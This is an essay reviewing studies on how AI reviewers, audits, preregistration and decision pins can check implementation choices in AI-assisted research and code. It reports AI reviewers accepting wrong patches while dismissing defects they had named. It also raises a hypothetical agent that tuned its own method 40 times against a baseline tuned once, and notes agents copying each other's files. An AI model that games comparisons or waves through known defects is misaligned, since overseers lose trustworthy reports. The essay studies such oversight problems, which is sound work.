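Reading code was one of the AI reviewers' strengths that the scientists mentioned most often, in 28 comments. The reviewers had found bugs, data leakage and differences between the described and the implemented method. One scientist praised a review that compared a paper's equations with its code, and admitted not doing this regularly because "it would consume a substantial amount of time". An AI reviewer should therefore be compared with what referees actually do. If no referee would have opened the code, an AI reviewer that finds half of the problems is a large improvement.

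The most common complaint, made in 54 comments, was that the AI reviewers did not know a field's norms. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for giving too little detail to reproduce its analysis, although CERN keeps such material internal and physicists in the field expect this. Better knowledge of norms would reduce such false alarms, but it could also make a reviewer more willing to accept a common practice that distorts results. For example, dividing by answer length was normal in open-source code until Liu, Chen and colleagues worked out its effect.

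Adding more AI reviewers helps less than adding people with different backgrounds. Kim and colleagues paired criticisms of the same paper from two different reviewers. Both criticisms made the same point in 21% of pairs when the reviewers were AI systems, and in about 3% when they were human. One AI reviewer raised about 27% of the points a human reviewer had made, and three together raised 46%.

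Newer models did not clearly find more of the problems that human reviewers raised. On a benchmark built from the same ratings, Claude Opus 4.5 recovered 38% of the best human criticisms and Opus 4.7 recovered 39%, while GPT-5.2 recovered 32% and GPT-5.4 only 27%. All of them could make at most five criticisms per paper. When the limit rose to fifteen, GPT-5.4 recovered 42% with no loss of precision, so part of its low recall came from the limit rather than its ability.

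### Plausible but wrong patches

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, November 2026) tested the newest models in these studies. Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 each reviewed 90 patches (small code changes) that AI agents had written to fix reported issues in Django, a web framework. All the patches had passed a benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard, based mostly on stronger tests. The models could read the code and run their own tests. Each worked at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering.

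| Model | Wrong patches accepted, low effort | Medium effort | High effort | Correct patches rejected, high effort | Cost per review, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% | 2 of 35 | $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% | 3 of 35 | $0.047 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% | 4 of 35 | $0.008 |

Raising the effort setting helped, but every model accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches at every setting. For Opus, nearly all the improvement came between low and medium effort. Two of the three authors work on a tool that uses AI reviewers to approve code, so they had no obvious motive to make such reviewers look bad.

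In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the model named the defect that made the patch wrong but decided that it did not matter. That decision may sometimes have been right. According to an AI system that later examined the 55 wrong patches, the issue may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked in 32 of them. If so, the issue left the behaviour open, as a research plan leaves an implementation choice open, and the test enforced one option. Where the issue clearly did require the behaviour, Opus at high effort accepted only one of six wrong patches, but six patches are too few to support a firm conclusion.

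Opus accepted 71% of wrong patches when it relied on its memory of the official fix, and 46% otherwise. Harder patches could explain part of the difference, but a model may also check code less closely when it recognises the solution.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (March 2026) reports a smaller set of tests that show the same weakness on a choice resembling those in research code. Each test used a short Python function with one planted bug. AI reviewers' detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending largely on how much specialised knowledge the function required. One function used the wrong method to interpolate an interest rate between known values. In all five runs, the reviewer raised a different concern, about whether the data was sorted, and declared the implementation correct.

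Measured rates from the Django results can replace some of the invented numbers in the opening account. Opus at high effort flagged 55% of the wrong patches and 6% of the correct ones, close to the 50% and 5% assumed there. Patches are not implementation choices, so these rates are only a rough guide. If the AI system reviewed 200 choices once each at these rates, it would cost about $24 and flag about 13 of them. A person who judged and tested each flagged choice at the pace assumed in the opening account would need about 30 hours, three times as long as making all the choices, and would spend most of that time on false alarms.

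If each test took 5 minutes of the person's time, the total would fall to about 4.5 hours, less than half the time needed to make the choices. AI reviewers can make tests this quick for some problems. Of the 232 reviews that rejected a patch, 216 included a demonstration, such as an input and the output it produced, which a person can confirm much faster than an argument. For the scoring rule that favoured one training method, the demonstration would be both scores, which an AI reviewer could compute from saved answers in seconds. For the averaging rule, the demonstration would be a set of training runs, so the reviewer would also need a large computing budget.

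### People and AI checking together

The largest experiment on sharing this work between people and AI used published social science studies. In *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams that worked without AI, used ChatGPT as an assistant, or gave ChatGPT only minimal guidance. Each team tried to reproduce a published result, looked for coding errors and proposed robustness checks, which test whether a finding holds under other reasonable analysis choices.

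Teams without AI reproduced 94% of results and AI-assisted teams 91%, while AI-led teams were 57 percentage points behind the teams without AI. Teams without AI also found significantly more major errors than the other two groups. AI-assisted teams found 0.4 more major errors per team than AI-led ones, according to a co-author's summary of the study. Compared with AI-led teams, the other two groups were 25 percentage points more likely to propose comprehensive robustness checks and 33 points more likely to carry them out. The robustness figures matter most for implementation choices, because a robustness check tests a choice.

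The final version appeared in 2026 as *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, but the working paper dates from January 2025, so the teams used versions of ChatGPT from before then. The poor result for AI-led teams is probably out of date, given the June 2026 paper *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*. The finding that assistance did not help people find more errors may hold for longer, since it also depends on how people use the model.

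Reproducing a result from its description could also reveal hidden choices. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) describes a system that writes the analysis code, runs it and revises it when the output differs from the published numbers. The differences often come from details the article left out, such as how the researchers treated missing values or which cases they excluded. If an agent has to try several options before the numbers match, it has found one of these choices and produced results for some of the alternatives. A person would learn this only if the agent kept its failed attempts.

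Experiments on ordinary code review likewise found little benefit from early AI tools. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 developers carried out 72 reviews of programs with planted problems, some starting from a review by ChatGPT. Developers who started from its review kept 89% of the issues it raised, but found no more high-severity problems than those who worked alone. They saved no time either, even when the researchers supplied an automated review better than any tool could then produce. *Automated Code Review in Practice* (2024) studied an AI reviewer in use at a company and found that pull requests took longer to close overall, possibly because developers spent time on the problems it reported. Newman and colleagues also report that people in the 2026 survey who used AI review had no less difficulty with the volume of pull requests.

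This is probably because developers who receive an automated review still read the code in addition to the review comments. Relying on the AI review alone would save time, but they would then find only the problems the AI system had found.

### Checking the AI's comments

The share of AI comments that developers accept varies widely. Volunteers in the 2024 experiment kept 89% of them, and OpenAI's developers changed their code after about half. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), developers adopted only 16.6% of suggestions from AI agents, compared with 56.5% of those from human reviewers. The adopted AI suggestions also increased the code's length and complexity more than the adopted human ones did.

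These adoption rates don't show whether people separated the good comments from the bad. A low rate may mean that the suggestions were poor or that nobody read them, and a high one may mean that developers accepted them without checking. The same study found that more than 95% of AI comments were about improving code or finding defects, while human reviewers also passed on knowledge and asked questions to understand the code. "Why do we average within each answer?" would be a question of this kind.

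Working with AI can also make it harder for colleagues to check one another. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (Farach et al., 2026) describes teams that had to write an empirical paper using several AI tools. The tools produced material faster than the teams could evaluate it together. Each person worked with an AI system in private, so the others lacked the background to judge the results. If one researcher dismisses an AI reviewer's warning in a private session, the rest of the team may never learn of the warning.

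In the Nature-family study, the 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms, or just under ten minutes each, including the time to read the papers. That is somewhat less than the 15 minutes assumed for judging a choice in the opening account, though these scientists were experts in the right subfields. When two of them rated the same criticism, they agreed 86% of the time on whether it was correct, but only 60% of the time on which of three levels of significance it had. Disagreements about whether a correct criticism matters are easier to settle when the AI reviewer has run the experiment both ways and reports the two results.

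## Recording choices so that they can be checked

An AI reviewer has to search for the choices in a piece of code unless the maker lists them. Suppose the maker in the opening account lists all 200 choices, and the list lets the checker flag all four consequential ones instead of two, with the same number of false alarms. The check then takes about 33 hours instead of 28, because there are two more choices to judge and test, but the time per consequential choice caught falls from 14 hours to 8. If the maker has also run the alternatives, so that the checker needs only five minutes to read each result, the whole check takes about 6.3 hours. That is less than the ten hours it took to make the choices, but it doesn't include the maker's extra work.

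A useful record of choices needs to include the alternatives and, where possible, what they would have produced, because readers seldom think of alternatives themselves. In *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026), 48 people with some training in statistics saw the results of AI-generated data analyses. One display showed a single analysis with an extreme result, along with the code and a reason for each decision behind the analysis. Participants moved their own estimates towards that result, and when asked what they would try next, they rarely suggested a specific alternative. A second display showed three or nine analyses side by side, with the decisions that separated them. Participants relied less on the extreme results when they used this display, though they found the task more demanding. Showing nine analyses instead of three brought diminishing returns.

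### Decision pins

*Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (Mitsui, 2026) proposes a record that a computer can run, called a decision pin. It has three parts: a point that the specification leaves open, an input on which two readings of that point give different results, and the result that a person chose. For example, a specification for computing the volume of a sphere might not say what to do with a negative radius. A radius of −2 would work as the input because one reading gives an error and the other gives −33.51. A radius of 3.5 would not work, since both readings give the same volume.

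To make a pin, a language model lists the open points in the specification. For each point, it writes two throwaway programs that differ only there, and it keeps an input only if the two programs give different results on it. A person then picks one of the two results. The pin can later serve both as an instruction to the agent that writes the real code and as a test of that code.

For the averaging rule, the input could be the batch from the first worked example, which gives a loss of 1.5 under one rule and 1.1 under the other. A batch with two answers of 50 tokens each would not distinguish the rules, since both give 1.5. Running the pin takes a fraction of a second and needs no training. It shows which rule the code follows, but not whether the rule affects the study's conclusion.

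Mitsui tested the method on 40 small programming tasks, each with one deliberate gap in its description. Every task comes with two reference programs that fill the gap differently and are otherwise meant to behave alike. The benchmark checks whether a proposed input exposes the gap by running both programs on it and comparing the outputs, so no person or model has to judge. A model drafted the tasks from 125 existing problems, and automatic checks and a review removed most of the drafts.

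Ordinary checks often missed the gap. Three models wrote 600 sets of tests for these tasks, and 43% of the sets had no test that distinguished the two readings. When a model reviewed the finished code and tests for departures from the user's intent, it named the gap in only 4 of 30 reviews. When it reviewed the description instead, it named the gap every time, but it typically listed seven points, and overall only about one in six of its points concerned the planted gap. Some of the others may also have been real choices, but a person would still have had to read them.

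With the full method, each of two models produced a separating input for 37 of the 40 gaps (92.5%). Some of these inputs separated the programs for an irrelevant reason, such as a bug in one of them, so the share of usable pins was 85% for one model and 90% for the other. Mitsui then used the pins to classify 703 programs that models had written without seeing the pins, and the results matched the benchmark's classification 96% to 97% of the time. In the worst case, a pin based on a faulty reference program misclassified ten sound programs.

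Mitsui is unusually explicit about claims that failed. An early draft reported a false-alarm rate, but the measurement only compared the two reference programs with each other, so Mitsui withdrew it. The experiment's plan required pins to guide new code better than written rules did on both models, but the pins did not meet this requirement. Models followed the pin on its own input in all 210 attempts, but on other inputs a sentence that stated exactly when the rule applied worked as well as the pin. Mitsui also includes a step that reruns every stored pin when someone adds a new one, to catch conflicts between decisions, but too few conflicts arose to evaluate it.

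In one of those conflicts, which such a step could catch, a stored decision let a function accept fractional numbers, while a separate rule required the model to reject invalid input. Two models given both treated 3.5 as invalid and wrote code that rejected it. When asked to compare the rules, neither model found the conflict in five attempts each, but running the pin revealed it immediately.

### Plans fixed before the data

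Preregistration is an older way to record choices. Researchers publicly deposit their design and analysis plan before they see the data. They then cannot pick the option that gave the best result without departing from the plan. A checker can also compare the analysis with the plan, which makes it possible to judge clearly choices that would otherwise be ambiguous.

In practice, most plans leave much of the analysis undecided. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* (Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues, 2020) scored 105 plans, mostly from psychology and related fields, on 29 choices that researchers could exploit. A choice scored 0 if the plan did not restrict it, 1 if the plan restricted it partly, 2 if the plan settled it completely and 3 if the plan also ruled out any departure. The median plan averaged 0.57 among those written on a loosely structured form and 0.81 among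 those written on a form with 26 specific questions. The best plan averaged 1.47. The top score was very strict, but a plan that only partly restricted every choice would have averaged 1.

The specific questions helped most where they named the choice. Criteria for drawing a conclusion, such as the significance threshold, appeared in 98% of the plans written with specific questions but only 15% of the loosely structured ones. For the treatment of missing data, the shares were about 70% and 19%. Neither form had a question about the estimation method or software package, and more than 90% of plans of both kinds left these out. A training library's default averaging rule would probably go unrecorded too. Researchers chose which form to use, so more careful ones may have preferred the longer version.

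Authors also depart from their plans without telling readers. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) examined early preregistered studies in *Psychological Science*. It had to exclude 11 of 38 plans because the final version could not be identified or lacked basic details. Of the remaining 27 studies, two followed the plan, one disclosed every departure, and 24 had at least one undisclosed departure. The most common undisclosed departures were in the statistical analysis (13 studies) and the rules for excluding data (12 studies). A later, smaller check, *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals*, found that 28% of papers either kept to the plan or disclosed every change.

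These departures may have been sensible, since a plan can turn out to be unworkable, but they leave a checker with a plan that no longer describes what happened. Comparing plan and paper was also hard, because researchers changed their terms between the two and rarely gave enough detail in either. One study reported a departure the way a checker would want, naming the choice, the alternative and the outcome. The researchers said that they had excluded four participants for a reason that was not in the plan, and that including them did not change any result.

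A plan also can't show that a choice is harmless. If researchers commit in advance to averaging within each answer, nobody can accuse them of picking the rule to get their result, but the result may still depend on that rule.

### Peer review that starts from the code

*Review the Code, Not the Story* (Chen, 2026) proposes that an AI system run by the conference or journal write the summary of an experiment that human reviewers read. Authors would submit their code, data, software environment, experiment scripts and baselines, along with a short list of claims. For each claim, they would give the supporting script, the measure and the methods compared. The AI system would rebuild the environment, inspect the code, run the experiments and match each claim to the results, then write the summary from what it found. Authors could not edit the summary, but they could correct a misunderstanding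 by changing the code or the list of claims, which would trigger a new run. People would still judge whether the work is new and important, and decide whether to accept it.

Chen illustrates this with a submission about an invented method for scheduling network traffic. The submission makes three claims: the method reduces delays, maintains the rate of data transfer when some data is lost, and works on real 5G networks. The system finds that five runs support the first claim, but only on artificial traffic. It marks the second as partly supported, because one baseline failed in the hardest test and there were only three runs. Nothing in the submission supports the third. A polished paper could have made these differences in support harder to see.

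The package would also include a report on whether the authors treated the baselines fairly. That might expose an agent that tuned its own method 40 times and the baseline once, but only if the submission includes records of those runs. Luo and colleagues' experiment with logs showed that an auditor needs such records to detect several kinds of flaw.

Rerunning the code reproduces the authors' choices along with their results. If a script divides the loss by answer length, it will do the same on the journal's computers, and the system will mark the claim as supported. To test that choice, the system would have to recognise the line as a choice and try the alternative, and AI reviewers have so far had most trouble with details that papers leave out. Chen's paper is a proposal, and no journal or conference has tested this version of it. Its caution about AI agents is based on benchmarks from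 2024 and 2025, on which the best agents scored 21%, so it probably understates how well current agents could rebuild and run the experiments.

### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which examine people instead of documents. Independent auditors with deep access to an AI company pick a contribution, such as a completed experiment or a change to a training recipe, and study it without telling the team. They then call the people responsible to a meeting at short notice, which lasts up to about 90 minutes and resembles the oral defence of a thesis. The team may use AI tools to find and display its work, but not to analyse it or produce answers.

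The auditors ask what the contribution does, why the team designed it that way, how it can fail and what changed during the work. The team must thoroughly understand the design, the behaviour of the code and the process it followed, but good familiarity with the findings and analysis is enough. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since the field often can't. No single person has to know everything, as long as somebody on the team can answer questions about each important aspect.

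A team passes if it shows adequate understanding in every area examined. Gaps in a less important part, or gaps caused by a recent departure, can lead to a conditional pass with a deadline for closing them. One critical gap is enough to fail. The company must then pause the release of every system that depends on the contribution, even for internal use, until the auditors verify that the team has closed the gap. After repeated failures, the unit can lose its permission to release anything and be forced to withdraw earlier releases. The team can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal. Individuals are not disciplined, so they have less reason to bluff.

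The proposal gives a fictional example of a team that has built a system to train many versions of a model, rank them by a combined score and pass the best one to other teams. The team leader explains the design well, but when asked about runs that stop early, says that the system leaves them out. The code instead fills in their missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could come first. Reviewers had approved every pull request, and nobody had noticed. The team fails. It could not have listed this implementation choice in a record, because the leader believed that the code did something else.

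A second fictional case shows a limit of the method. An engineer reruns a benchmark after a suspicious six-point swing and reports only the second result. The engineer can describe what happened but can't justify dropping the first run. The team still passes, because the audit tests understanding and addresses poor scientific judgement through advice. A team that can explain its averaging rule would also pass, even if its conclusion depended on that rule.

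#### How many audits are enough

Nobody could audit everything, so Bodkin and colleagues propose sampling. If a share f of contributions would fail, a randomly chosen one passes with probability 1 − f, and n of them all pass with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^n

With a failure rate of 25%, 16 audits give a 98.998% chance of finding at least one failure, just short of 99%, and 17 give 99.2%. With a failure rate of 5%, reaching 99% takes 90 audits. The table gives the numbers Bodkin and colleagues calculated.

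| Failure rate | Audits for a 50% chance | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The formula assumes that auditors choose at random and that failures are independent. If the 17 audits cover only four teams, and everything a team makes passes or fails together, the auditors have only four independent chances to find a failure, and the probability of finding one drops from 99% to 68%. The formula also assumes that the audit catches every team that lacks understanding. If it catches only 60% of them, a true failure rate of 25% appears as 15%, and a 99% chance of finding a failure requires 29 audits.

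Finding at least one failure is also much easier than finding most of them. If a company makes 1,000 contributions in a quarter and 250 would fail an audit, auditing 17 will find about four failures. The company can tell from those that its staff are losing track of the work, but someone who wants to rely on one particular experiment learns little unless the auditors happened to pick it.

### Choices that nobody lists

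The main objection to records is that the maker decides what goes into them. A maker who never saw the averaging rule as a choice won't pin it or include it in a plan or a list of claims. Better forms help only with choices somebody has already thought of. Asking a model to list the open points helps more, but Mitsui acknowledges that a model also drafted the benchmark's gaps, so they were all gaps a model could recognise.

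If a second agent implements the same plan without seeing the first agent's work, comparing the two programs can sometimes reveal choices that neither agent noticed making. Wherever the programs differ, the plan probably left a choice open.

*When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that this can work. Gao and Xiao gave 150 Claude Code agents ten years of trading records for a large US stock fund and asked each to test six hypotheses, including whether trading volume had changed. Agents that measured volume in dollars found that it had risen by 6.1% a year, while agents that counted shares found that it had fallen by 4.6%. This choice accounted for 95% of the variance in the agents' answers about volume, and comparing one agent from each group would have exposed it. Asking a more exact question does not remove the problem. The agents that Bertran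 and colleagues used knew in advance which quantity to estimate and still disagreed.

The method fails when the agents tend to make the same choice. All 150 of Gao and Xiao's agents fitted a trend line to the data. None used an approach that 58% of human teams had used in a similar study, although the wording of the instructions may have discouraged it. To measure market efficiency, every Claude Opus agent used one family of measures and 87% of the Claude Sonnet agents used another, so comparing two Opus agents would never have revealed that choice.

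Mixing models from different companies often helps, but not always. Of the 150 Claude agents, 60 measured volume in shares, compared with 34 of 35 agents running OpenAI's Codex models. Two random Claude agents would therefore differ about 48% of the time, two Codex agents about 6%, and one of each about 59%. Mitsui cites a similar result for short programs written from ambiguous descriptions, where two programs from the same model behaved differently on 28% of inputs and two from different models on 57%.

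The agents also have to work separately. In Gao and Xiao's trial runs, agents with access to one another's files copied from them. In a later stage of the experiment, each agent saw the five top-rated reports and could revise its own. Estimates from agents using the same kind of measure then moved much closer together, but mainly through imitation. On trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars.

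In a training experiment, final scores are often too noisy to reveal the differences between two programs. Running both on the same small batch, as with a pin, is quicker and more precise.

Because many of their 150 agents rediscovered the same few choices, Gao and Xiao next asked one agent to list them. The agent read a published paper with its data and code and wrote down every decision it could find and the alternatives. A second agent removed the indefensible alternatives before anyone had seen a result. Other agents ran combinations of the rest and checked the code. Across ten papers from a management journal, the first agent found between 10 and 28 decisions per paper. The papers mostly did not mention the decisions with the greatest power to overturn their conclusions. In one paper, the conclusion held in 58% of the analyses that used the paper's definition of the outcome, but in only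 2% of those that used another.

"Held" is a demanding standard, since the effect had to keep its direction and stay statistically significant under a test that the agents had selected. The ten papers were not a random sample, and only alternatives that an agent proposed were tried. Still, the method found important choices that the authors had not recorded, and it needed only their data and code.

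### What the records cost

These methods divide the work very differently between the maker and everyone else.

| Method | Work for the maker | Work for others |
|---|---|---|
| Decision pins | Two throwaway programs per open point, which a model writes | A person chooses between two results for each point |
| Preregistration | Up to 26 questions before the study, and disclosure of every later change | About two hours to score one plan in detail |
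| Code-first review | A package that runs on another computer, and a list of claims | The venue pays for the computing |
| Comprehension audit | About 7 hours of staff time | About 45 hours of auditors' time |
| Second implementation | None beyond a usable plan | About $3.50 per agent run in Gao and Xiao's experiment |
| List made by another agent | Data and code in working order | $28 to $96 per paper |

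The audit figures come from a planned trial of 22 audits. Bodkin and colleagues expect it to take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, not counting the auditors' introduction to the company. At that rate, the 17 audits needed for a 25% failure rate would take auditors about 770 hours, and the 90 needed for a 5% rate would take about 4,100. The two agent-based methods need far fewer resources, but Gao and Xiao's agents analysed existing data and didn't have to train any models.

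A less obvious drawback of pins is that a person has to settle each pinned choice instead of delegating it. If comparing two results took one minute, 200 pins would take more than three hours, a third of the time needed to make all the choices by hand. Mitsui did not measure how long people take. The saving would have to come from reuse. A preregistration describes one study, but a laboratory that has settled on an averaging rule could run the same pin against every training script its agents write afterwards. Mitsui has not yet tested whether that saves time, or whether a system can recognise when a new script involves a choice that has already been settled.
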